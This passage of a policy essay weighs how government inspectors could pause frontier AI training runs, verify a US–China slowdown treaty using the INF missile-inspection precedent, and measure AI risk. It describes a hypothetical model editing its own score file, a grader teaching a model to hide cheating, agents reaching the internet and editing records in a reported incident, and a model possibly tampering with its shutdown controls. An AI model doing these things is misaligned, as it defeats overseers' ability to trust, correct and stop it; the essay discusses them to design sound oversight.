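- the developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company corrects the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The framework includes no power to stop a training run. It also offers several ways to restrain the agency. One would require the agency to ask a court for each remedy, with temporary measures for imminent dangers that would lapse if the court did not uphold them. Another would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. That restriction would suit an agency that only reads reports, but it would waste an embedded inspector's knowledge of any danger that neither the company nor the evaluator had written down.

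Amodei's November outline proposes that the government should be able to block releases, internal deployments and frontier training that present "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. Amodei still opposes a general pause in AI development, which is consistent with this proposal because stopping one dangerous run would let the others continue. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He still supports the power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

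The bills in Congress divide the power in different ways. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The secretary would need a written finding for a final order but could issue a provisional one on a preliminary determination, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Provisional orders would last 45 days and final ones 90, renewable only on a new finding. The company would get a fast hearing, and the government would have to prove its case. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and PolicyRisk lists up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

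These orders could be used only against a catastrophic risk, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, from one incident. Under the bill, the orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. A licensed verifier who saw such a danger would have up to 72 hours to refer it to the government, but the secretary would not have to act on the referral.

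The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security issue orders to developers after a serious incident, and would require it to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The department could order a return to an earlier version of a system, for example, but would have to consider whether an order might disrupt critical infrastructure. That requirement is sensible for a model that hospitals or power companies already rely on, but the department could not prevent an incident with orders it can issue only afterward.

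Two other proposals work more like the meat inspector's mark. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer that stayed out of the Energy Department's testing programme would face fines of at least $1 million a day, as Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains. ControlAI, a campaign group, would require developers to get a licence before training a model with more than 10^25 operations. Wills's proposed ban on large training runs without supervision would have a similar effect, though it would give supervisors much more discretion over how strict to be.

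The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can hold talks with the developer first, and can accept binding commitments instead. These powers apply to models on the EU market and don't include stopping a training run.

| Proposal or law | Release | Internal use | Training | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
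| Wills | Yes | Yes | Yes, by refusing or revoking a licence | Supervisors |
| OpenAI | No | No | No | The developer |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes | Unclear | No | An agency, perhaps through a court |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The government, after a set process |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Commerce secretary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, after an incident | Unclear | Unclear | Homeland security secretary |
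| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Unclear | No | Energy Department |
| ControlAI | Yes | Unclear | Yes, by refusing a licence | A new regulator |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Unclear | No | European Commission |

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei would also require a waiting period even if no one has found a danger. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

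Forecasters have mostly discussed how much the wait would slow AI down. Lifland's group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates are uncertain and not independent of each other.

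Critics who want much more time find this inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop instead of slowing down a little.

The wait would also guarantee an inspector time to examine a finished model before the company used it to develop its successor, without the inspector having to prove anything first. Someone would still have to decide whether a model was "significantly" more capable. The company could still use the model for other internal work during the wait, so the inspector would need a separate power to limit that.

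### An alarm on day 20

Consider a 60-day run in which a model practises programming tasks. On day 20, a monitor flags 14 transcripts in which the model seems to have edited the file that stores its own scores. The model can fetch web pages, and the company plans to use it for research from day 61. (The company and the figures are imaginary.)

A bank supervisor's approach might go like this, even with much shorter deadlines than banks usually get:

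- **Day 20:** the inspector asks the company for an explanation.
- **Day 23:** the company replies that the monitor is probably wrong.
- **Day 37:** the inspector's team finishes a two-week examination and concludes that the tampering is real.
- **Day 51:** after two weeks of review by managers, the agency sends a written finding with a 30-day deadline.
- **Day 60:** the run ends.
- **Day 81:** the deadline arrives.

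The company could have the model working on its successor for almost three weeks before it had to fix anything. But under Amodei's waiting period, it could not use the model for that research until day 120 at the earliest, so the same slow process would finish more than five weeks before that research could begin.

A mine inspector's approach would be much faster. On day 20, the inspector orders the company to save the model's current state, stop the run and keep the model away from other work. The engineers who can diagnose the problem stay, like the repair crew in a mine. Two specialists examine the transcripts for two days. If the tampering is real, the company goes back to a version from before the first edit, locks the score file and restarts. If one of the company's own scripts changed the file, the run continues from where it stopped.

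Few of the proposals would allow this. The FRONTIER Act covers training, but a model that cheats on its programming tasks does not obviously threaten 50 lives or $1 billion of property. Anthropic's June framework would not apply because the model has not been deployed. Amodei's outline might allow it, depending on what Congress counts as an unacceptable risk.

### The cost of a false alarm

Suppose the run uses 50,000 chips and each costs $3 an hour, including electricity. An idle day would then cost $3.6 million. A two-day stop, plus half a day to restart, would cost $9 million, about 4% of the run's total cost of $216 million.

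The delay may cost more than the chips. If the company earns $50 billion a year and expects the new model to add 10%, each day's delay could cost up to $13.7 million in revenue. The false alarm would then cost about $43 million in total. The true figure would probably be lower, because the company could use some of the chips for other work and some customers would buy later.

A stop that costs $43 million is worth it if it has at least a 4.3% chance of preventing $1 billion of damage. If only the cost of the chips is counted, the chance needs to be at least 0.9%. An inspector therefore would not need to be nearly certain of a danger on that scale before stopping a run for two days. But six false alarms in one run would add 15 days and $54 million in idle computing, a quarter of the cost of the run.

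The inspector could also choose a cheaper response, which is to let training continue but have the company disconnect the model from the internet, protect the logs and bar the model from other work. If the alarm is false, the company loses almost nothing. If it is real, the company loses the two days of training done during the examination, which cost $7.2 million. For tampering that affects only the model's scores, this response is better than stopping training entirely.

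A full stop makes sense when the inspector can't be confident that the model is contained, or when the model may be altering the evidence. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and edited their own records during the Hugging Face incident, so inspectors should test whether a model is isolated before they rely on that isolation.

The government should not have to pay for reasonable mistakes. At $9 million each, four to six false alarms would use up the annual budget estimated earlier for the inspectorate, and inspectors would soon become too afraid of making a mistake to stop anything. Mine law is a better model because the company bears the cost of a stop even when the inspector was wrong. Congress could reduce the unfairness to companies by limiting how long a stop may last without further approval.

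### Who should be able to stop a run?

The best arrangement would probably require higher approval for longer orders. One inspector could order a company to isolate a model. Two inspectors together could halt a run for up to 72 hours. The run could then restart unless the head of the inspectorate had confirmed the order in writing. A confirmed order might last up to 45 days, like a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, and the company could at any point ask a court to lift it. Extending it further would require a judge's approval.

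If only a cabinet secretary could stop a training run, the evidence would have to pass through several layers of officials first, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank. The secretary might also favour or punish particular companies. Inspectors are closer to the evidence, and requiring signatures from two of them would make it harder for one overzealous or corrupt inspector to misuse the power. But two inspectors should not be able to hold up a $216 million project for weeks on their own judgement.

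The opposite problem may be more common. An inspector who has worked beside the engineers for two years, and knows that a stop will cost them millions of dollars, may keep delaying it by asking for one more test. Agreeing on some triggers before the run begins would help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends clear risk thresholds at which development must stop, and emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders can call. It also proposes checkpoints where work continues only after the developers make a positive case that it is safe. With such rules in place, the company would normally stop the run itself, and the inspector would check that it had.

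### Pausing without losing the run

Developers already stop and restart large training runs regularly because machines fail. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, 419 of them unexpected. The system still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. A planned pause should be easier to handle than most of these failures.

To resume training properly, the company has to save the model's weights, the internal values that the training program uses to adjust them, the program's position in the training data and the grader's settings. When a model is learning from long tasks, thousands of agents may be partway through their work. The company can either freeze those tasks or discard and restart them.

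The company should first copy the logs to storage the model can't change, then disconnect the model from outside systems, save its state, and only then stop the chips. If agents are already attacking someone else's computers, the company should disconnect them first, even if it loses some evidence.

The company should also keep versions from throughout the run. If it kept only those from the last three days and the tampering began a week ago, it might have to start over. Saving a version every second day would limit the loss.

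Inspectors should ask for a rehearsal in the first week of a run. In the example above, the rehearsal would cost $1.8 million if the restart takes half a day. It would also show whether the stop command works when the model can't interfere with it. A model that can edit its own scores might be able to edit the program that shuts it down, so the controls should run on separate machines that the model can't access.

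## Could foreign inspectors verify a slowdown agreement?

A government that can stop dangerous training runs at home may still worry that companies abroad will continue theirs. Amodei's September 2026 plan therefore ended with coordination among governments worldwide. In July, more than a thousand AI company employees had asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. The United States and China have no agreement to slow down, and if they made one, each would want to check that the other was keeping it.

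*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the two countries send inspectors into each other's AI companies, an arrangement it calls Whole-Lab Inspection. Choussat and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

### How Whole-Lab Inspection would work

The inspectors would have physical access to the company's offices and data centres. They could watch people work, question them and examine the hardware.

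The inspectors would also have read-only access to the company's messages, work logs, code and computing records. Choussat and Khoja compare this to what a company's head of information security can see. They think it would be easy to arrange, because most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments. AI agents would search the records and report possible violations to the inspectors.

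The inspectors would look for forbidden work by checking what each computing job is for, starting with the jobs that use the most computing power. Suppose a company declares that one of its data centres only runs finished models for customers, but the computing records show 8,000 chips there working at the same rate day and night for 12 days, although customers send far fewer requests at night. The job saves a very large file every few hours, as a training run does, and its code adjusts the model's weights. Messages show that six engineers from the training team moved to the project a month ago. Each of these facts might have an innocent explanation, but together they would be very hard to explain as serving customers.

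Inspectors could use the same access to check other limits, such as how long AI agents may work on research unattended or which skills a company may train.

### Why start with people?

Many researchers would prefer to verify an agreement with technology that reveals less than inspectors would. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the hardware company Amodo, describes tools that would prove a narrow claim, for example that certain chips are running a finished model and not training a new one, without revealing the weights or the training data. Amodo is building a pilot system around a single rack of chips.

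*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a country that wants to cheat could probably get around both the security features inside chips and monitoring devices attached to them until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their effectiveness is unclear, according to the paper, because it depends on how many people know about the cheating and how well they lie.

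Choussat and Khoja argue that inspectors with enough access would not need the new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for tools that don't exist yet. This is a good reason to start with human inspectors, but they might still fail against a company whose own government was helping it to lie. They would be especially unwise to rely on the host company's AI agents to search its records, since the company could train the agents to overlook violations.

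### Thirteen years outside two missile factories

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted resident inspectors from each other during the Cold War. Their 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. In July 1988, 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres northeast of Moscow, and 22 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, Utah.

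The American inspectors had a difficult job because the Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, that looked much like the banned SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official US history, explains how they told the two apart. They could not enter the factory, so they watched its exits day and night, patrolled the fence, and weighed and measured any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. The treaty also let them X-ray a missile inside its container to check its second stage, which was 20 centimetres longer on an SS-25 than on an SS-20. They could have a container opened eight times a year.

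The X-ray machine, called CargoScan, caused the worst dispute. On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. Soviet officials had not yet agreed that the machine was ready and would not let the Americans scan the railcar. It sat in a building in the American compound for eight days while the two governments talked. Then the Soviets took it away, and two more left without a scan. The American commander could not stop them, but he had photographs taken and asked to see inside the first container, which the Soviets opened. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. The experts agreed on new procedures after five days, and the machine was working by the end of the month.

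By then the inspectors had worked at Votkinsk for almost 21 months without their most important instrument, relying mainly on measurements and visual checks. This supports Choussat and Khoja's view that people can start before the technology is ready, although the US government did not consider the monitoring fully operational until the instrument worked.

For larger problems, the treaty created a Special Verification Commission, where officials from both sides discussed compliance. It met 23 times between 1988 and 2001, according to the Acronym Institute. The commission was much less useful after the inspections ended. The factory monitoring stopped on 31 May 2001, as Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* had announced, but the ban on missiles had no end date. From 2013 the United States complained that Russia was violating the ban with a new missile. It called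 a meeting of the commission in 2016, but the meeting made no progress, according to Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspectors might not have settled that dispute, but an AI agreement should let inspectors stay for as long as its limits last.

The INF Treaty shows that rival governments can host each other's inspectors for years and settle serious disputes about their work. It is a weaker precedent for letting inspectors read everything inside an AI developer. Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors entered each other's military bases and counted warheads by hand. The INF Treaty did let inspectors into missile bases, but the text in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* excludes missile factories from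 those visits. An AI developer is more like a factory because it holds the knowledge of how to make the next model.

Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found a similar pattern in other treaties. It analysed 99 ways of checking compliance with arms-control agreements and found that inspectors from a rival state tend to get detailed access to particular items, while inspectors from international bodies get broader access to whole areas. Whole-Lab Inspection would give a rival's inspectors both detailed and broad access. An international body might find it easier to get broad access, but more countries could then learn each company's secrets.

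### Theft and spying

An inspector who can read a company's code can copy its methods, at least from memory. Choussat and Khoja reply that this would change little, because AI companies already leak secrets. Employees move between companies and share discoveries on internal chat, and foreign governments can bribe staff or break into computers. They argue that if one country raced ahead, its rival would soon steal enough to catch up.

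Determined governments can probably steal a lot, but stealing takes time and sometimes fails, whereas an inspector would get the current code every day. A stolen method would be less valuable while both countries kept to the agreement, but very valuable if the agreement collapsed. Some secrets are also dangerous in themselves. A Chinese inspector who could read all of Anthropic's or OpenAI's messages in 2026 might have learned about the weaknesses in internet cryptography before most of the people who needed to repair them.

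A secrecy rule like the INF Treaty's would not stop foreign inspectors from passing secrets to their own government. The inspection rules, included in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, forbade inspectors to disclose what they learned without their own government's permission. This barred a Soviet inspector from talking to a newspaper but not from telling Soviet missile designers, so the factory's secrets were safe mainly because he never went inside.

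Alternatively, an AI system could screen the code and report only possible violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes this and full-time auditors inside companies among 28 ways to check a ban on AI research. Both countries would have to trust the system, and the inspectors would need proof that it had read all the code.

Inspectors could also recruit spies among the employees they meet. Choussat and Khoja again reply that governments can already bribe or coerce insiders. The INF Treaty dealt with this risk by restricting the inspectors. The host government could reject any resident inspector by name and send escorts with those it accepted. At Votkinsk, the American inspectors lived on about 2.5 acres and had to ask a day in advance to leave.

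Similar restrictions would make Whole-Lab Inspection much less useful, because inspectors need to talk to engineers freely. Scher suggests that an official from the interviewee's own country might oversee interviews. That would discourage recruitment, but a Chinese engineer is unlikely to report a secret project with a Chinese official in the room.

Inspectors' access could also help their country sabotage its rival's data centres. Choussat and Khoja suggest that if one country refused or withdrew from inspections, the other could still slow its AI development through export controls or cyberattacks on training runs. A government that expected such attacks would be unlikely to want the attacker's inspectors to study its computer systems beforehand.

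### Hidden data centres

Inspectors inside known companies cannot see a secret project somewhere else, so Choussat and Khoja propose counting chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare those companies' sales records with the chips in declared data centres, then use satellite images and electricity records to look for any chips unaccounted for.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites research that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The paper estimates that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually find a data centre with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment, but a site with the computing power of 100 H100s fits in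 a shipping container.

Those estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government secretly running a data centre equivalent to 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal. If each H100 did 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, the larger site would reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations in about a month, and the smaller one in almost ten months. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can.

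Much smaller sites could still produce useful research. Scher cites a study of the technical advances behind two well-known models. It found that researchers had developed about half of those advances using less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want more chips. If it tried to use a declared data centre, inspectors there could notice an unfamiliar training method.

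Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the best way to find secret projects. A country could offer informants money and asylum for their families. But as AI does more of the research, a secret project would need fewer people, so fewer could report it.

An agreement could also let inspectors demand to visit a suspicious building at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand such inspections, and the host may not refuse, but no country has ever requested one.

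### When allowed and forbidden work look alike

At Votkinsk, a legal missile differed from a banned one by 20 centimetres, but software has no physical dimension that inspectors could measure to tell permitted work from banned work. Training a model on programming tasks to make it write safer code might also make it better at AI research. The same agents that fix a customer's website during the day could test new training methods at night.

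Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors look at which skills the training data targets and measure how much more capable the model becomes. They would allow training that makes models safer and forbid training that improves certain other skills. These checks would catch a large, obvious violation but would be less reliable in close cases, because models may recognise a test and researchers cannot predict well how much a given change should improve a model. Scher concludes that an unexplained gain in capability is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove a violation.

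Negotiators could make the inspectors' job easier by choosing limits that are simple to measure. A cap on the computing power used in any training run would be much easier to check than a ban on "capabilities research". But companies could still make progress under the cap by finding better methods, so the agreement would slow them less.

### How a treaty inspector's job differs

Domestic inspectors would judge whether a company manages its risks well, while treaty inspectors would only check whether it has kept to an agreed limit.

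| | Domestic inspector | Treaty inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the company handling its risks properly? | Has the company exceeded the limit? |
| What they may examine | Whatever they think matters, within the law | What the two governments have agreed |
| If they find a problem | They can ask for changes or, if necessary, stop the work | They record it and tell their own government |
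| Who settles a dispute | The inspectorate's managers, then a court | The two governments |

In the imaginary eight-week training run, a domestic inspector discovered that a change to the grader was teaching the model to hide its cheating. A treaty inspector would have no reason to object to that run if it stayed within the treaty's limit on computing power, but would have to report any run that exceeded the limit, even if the model was safe.

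Treaty inspectors also shouldn't give safety advice. If a Chinese inspector told an American company how to repair its grader, the company might suspect an attempt to slow it down or damage its model. The INF inspectors had to avoid interfering with the factory's work, and their monthly reports could contain only facts, such as the number of missiles that left and their measurements. A member of each side signed each report, and the host could add comments.

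Because treaty inspectors cannot order a company to stop, the agreement should specify what happens during a dispute. The argument over the X-ray machine took about a month to settle, which is a third of a three-month training run. An AI agreement could require the company to pause a disputed job and preserve its records until the two governments had examined the evidence. A country could leave the INF Treaty on six months' notice, which is long enough to complete two such runs. Inspectors should therefore keep their access throughout any notice period, when each government would have the most reason to worry about what the other was training.

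## Where does the comparison with banks fail?

A treaty inspector would have an agreed limit to check. A bank supervisor has one too, because US law sets out what must happen when a bank runs short of capital (the owners' money that absorbs its losses). An inspector at a frontier AI developer would have no such limit. Banks and AI developers differ in several other ways, but only some of these weaken the case for embedded inspectors.

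### What a capital shortfall triggers

Bank regulators use capital as a substitute for a direct measure of safety. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, explains that nobody can observe a bank's risk of failure in the way that an environmental agency can measure a factory's pollution, so regulators could not check compliance with a rule that capped this risk at 1%. They instead require banks to hold more capital against the kinds of assets that have proved riskier in the past.

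*Title 12* of the U.S. Code attaches consequences to this substitute. The table applies the simplest current measure, capital as a share of total assets, to an imaginary bank with $100 billion in assets.

| Capital | Category | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| $4 billion or more | At least adequately capitalised | The bank may not pay a dividend that would take it below the minimum |
| Below $4 billion | Undercapitalised | The bank must normally submit a plan to restore its capital within 45 days. Until the regulator accepts it, the bank generally can't grow, buy another company or start a new line of business |
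| Below $3 billion | Significantly undercapitalised | The regulator must take at least one strong measure, such as making the bank sell shares or dismiss executives |
| $2 billion or less | Critically undercapitalised | Within 90 days the regulator must appoint a receiver to take over the bank, or record why another step would work better and get the deposit insurer to agree |

A decision not to appoint a receiver lapses after another 90 days unless the regulator justifies it again.

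### Why no AI figure could do the same

An AI figure would need three properties before a law could attach consequences like these to it. Outsiders would have to be able to calculate it the same way for every company. Evidence would have to connect it to harm. And a company with a bad figure would need a way to improve it that also made its models safer, just as selling shares improves a bank's figure and makes the bank safer.

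The candidate that has attracted the most attention is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers measure it after the first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's figures and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

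Outsiders cannot yet check the loss figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured loss on text from its own codebase. An inspectorate could largely solve this problem by writing its own secret test text and running every developer's model on it.

The bigger problem is that loss measures capability rather than safety, and it misses much of the capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which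 can teach a model to cheat.

Developers could also game the limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that an extremely capable model need not use the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it might stay within the limit. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing.

Other proposed figures have similar weaknesses:

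- Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of computing power that a company spends on improving capabilities at 15%. An auditor could verify the share, but it would not show whether the resulting model was dangerous. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define which work should count, and concluded that the boundaries were too fuzzy for a perfect measure.
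- Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Nobody knows what level of any of these would be safe.
- Some developers name dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic training to make biological weapons, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. These thresholds come closest to a capital requirement, but each company sets its own.

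### Does a missing measure favour discretion?

Bennett argues that the lack of an agreed measure makes flexible supervision more attractive than fixed rules. A rule written now would probably rely on the wrong number, and a company could comply with it while becoming more dangerous.

The history of banking supports this. Federal supervision began in the 1860s, but Tarullo dates the first binding capital ratio to 1985. Before that, ratios were only guidelines, and supervisors had to judge a bank's loans and managers for themselves. Binding rules then created new problems. Early international rules required no capital for credit lines of up to a year, so banks offered many that lasted just under a year, a pattern that took people inside the banks to notice.

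Discretion also makes supervisors' work hard to judge. Tarullo observes that Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, so when one fails, it is hard to establish what they should have done. AI inspectors would have the same problem, with no capital rules to fall back on.

Suppose an inspector plants 100 examples of misbehaviour in a developer's logs, and the company's monitoring catches 70. The inspector demands 90, but she has no evidence that 90 is safe or that 70 isn't, and her colleague at a rival developer has accepted 75. A judge can easily check whether a bank's capital is below 2% of its assets, but would have little basis for deciding whether the inspector's demand is justified. The judge would probably defer to the inspectorate, which would make judicial review almost worthless, or side with the company's experts, which would make the demand unenforceable.

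In 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Lawfare reported that informal negotiations ended both restrictions, and that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought this approach was working. Other developers could not tell from the outcome how to avoid the same treatment. Wills concedes that supervision can also leave companies unsure how to comply.

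Bennett is right about fixed safety thresholds, but the law can still impose duties that inspectors can count. For example, it could require a person to review every serious alert within 24 hours and the company to test its monitoring every month. A developer that missed either deadline could not give its agents new permissions until it caught up. Staff might click through alerts without reading them, so inspectors would need to check a sample of the reviews.

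For everything else, inspectors should write down their reasons and compare their demands across developers. After a year, they would know what monitoring at each company could catch, and a demand for 90 would be easier to defend. Banking law already combines numbers with judgement. A regulator that finds a bank in an unsafe condition can, after a hearing, treat the bank as if it were in a lower capital category.

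### Depending on the company's instruments

A bank supervisor can check a loan without relying on the bank's opinion of it. She needs the bank's file, but she can then examine the borrower's income and have someone else value the property. An AI inspector may need the model and also the developer's own tests and monitoring tools. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the Anthropic report it reviewed relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's internal tests of AI research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

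Outside tests are not an easy alternative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Banks differ less from developers here than they seem to. Tarullo points out that the capital large banks must hold against their trading can depend on their own risk models, and a faulty model can make the trades look safer than they are. But supervisors can compare a bank's predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that losses will exceed $10 million on 1% of days, they should do so on two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. If they do so on ten days, the model is probably wrong.

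AI inspectors could test monitoring similarly, by counting how much planted misbehaviour it catches. They cannot test a prediction that a model will not cause a catastrophe this way, because a year without one proves very little. This makes access to the company more necessary, since the best instruments are there. It also means the inspectorate needs money to build its own tests and keep them secret.

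### Few failures to study

More than 500 US banks have failed since 2008. When a failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, federal law requires the regulator's inspector general to review the supervision of that bank, normally within six months. Any member of Congress can ask for the report. New examiners can therefore study many cases in which their predecessors missed something.

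The record is less useful for the largest banks. Tarullo notes that most of these reports concern small banks, because governments have usually rescued big ones. Long experience also doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Why Financial Crises Recur* (Gorton and Zhang, 2025) describes mistakes that generations of policymakers have repeated.

AI inspectors would start with only a few well-documented cases to learn from, such as the Hugging Face incident and the break-ins by Anthropic's models. None was a catastrophe, so nobody knows what the months before one would look like. This somewhat weakens the case for embedding inspectors, because inexperienced ones will miss real warnings and raise false alarms.

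Congress could help by requiring a review after every serious AI incident or near miss, even if it caused no loss. Six months would be too long to wait for the results. Inspectors at every developer should get at least a preliminary account within 30 days, because other developers may have the same fault.

### Annual plans and faster releases

The Systemic Risk Centre describes the annual planning of bank supervision as manual and bureaucratic, with most priorities carried over from the previous year.

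If an AI developer released four models every seven weeks, it would release about 30 between one annual rating and the next. Even if many were only updates, inspectors could learn little about the last model from a rating based on the first.

The underlying technology is changing faster. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Even a month's delay matters more than it used to. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the situation as of 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz remarked that such a gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed quite long.

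Banks can also change quickly, because money is easy to move. A bank can switch to a riskier kind of lending much faster than a manufacturer can switch products. A developer can similarly move its chips from serving customers to training a new model. Financial events that once took days or weeks can now play out in minutes or hours, according to a later article from the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). Bank supervisors cope partly by monitoring continuously between annual ratings, and AI inspectors would need to do this even more.

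The speed of AI development therefore strengthens the case for a permanent team over an annual audit, but the team should not copy the Fed's calendar. It could plan three months ahead and revise the plan whenever a large training run starts, an agent gets new permissions or a test score jumps. Urgent repairs would have to be due within days.

At the developer with four new models, a team of 16 would have 560 person-days in the seven weeks. If the team only examined those models, it could spend 140 person-days on each, but nobody would be watching the next training run. It would do better to concentrate on what the models share, such as the grader and the monitoring system, and test each model mainly for what has changed.

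### Harm that nobody can undo

When a US bank fails, a receiver takes over and sells it or winds it up. Depositors normally get their insured money, up to $250,000 each, within a few days. Shareholders usually lose their investment. The banking system can withstand such failures, and Tarullo explains that regulators deliberately accept some because supervision strict enough to prevent them all would choke off lending.

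Governments can replace lost deposits and put new capital into banks, but they can't undo the theft of a model's weights, because the thief can make any number of copies. They also can't bring back people who die in a biological attack. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and are difficult to stop from spreading. The contrast is weaker for a financial crisis, which is much harder to repair than one bank's failure. Tarullo cites considerable evidence that crises permanently reduce an economy's output.

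A level of risk that is tolerable in banking might therefore be intolerable in AI. If each of 4,000 banks had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, about 40 would fail, and the insurance fund could probably pay for them if most were small. If each of five AI developers had a 1% chance per year of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be about 39%. The 1% figure is only illustrative, because nobody knows the true probability of such a catastrophe.

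This is one of the strongest reasons to embed inspectors, who may notice a danger before it causes harm, and to let them act on less proof than it takes to close a bank.

Large banks have to write plans for their failure, and AI developers should do the same. Inspectors could ask who would guard the weights if the developer went bankrupt, how it would switch off a model that hospitals use, and which organizations it would warn if someone stole a model that could break into their systems.

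### What would a developer get in return?

Banks accept supervision partly in exchange for charters, deposit insurance and emergency loans from the Fed. Tarullo notes that early supervisors got much of their influence from the threat to withhold these benefits.

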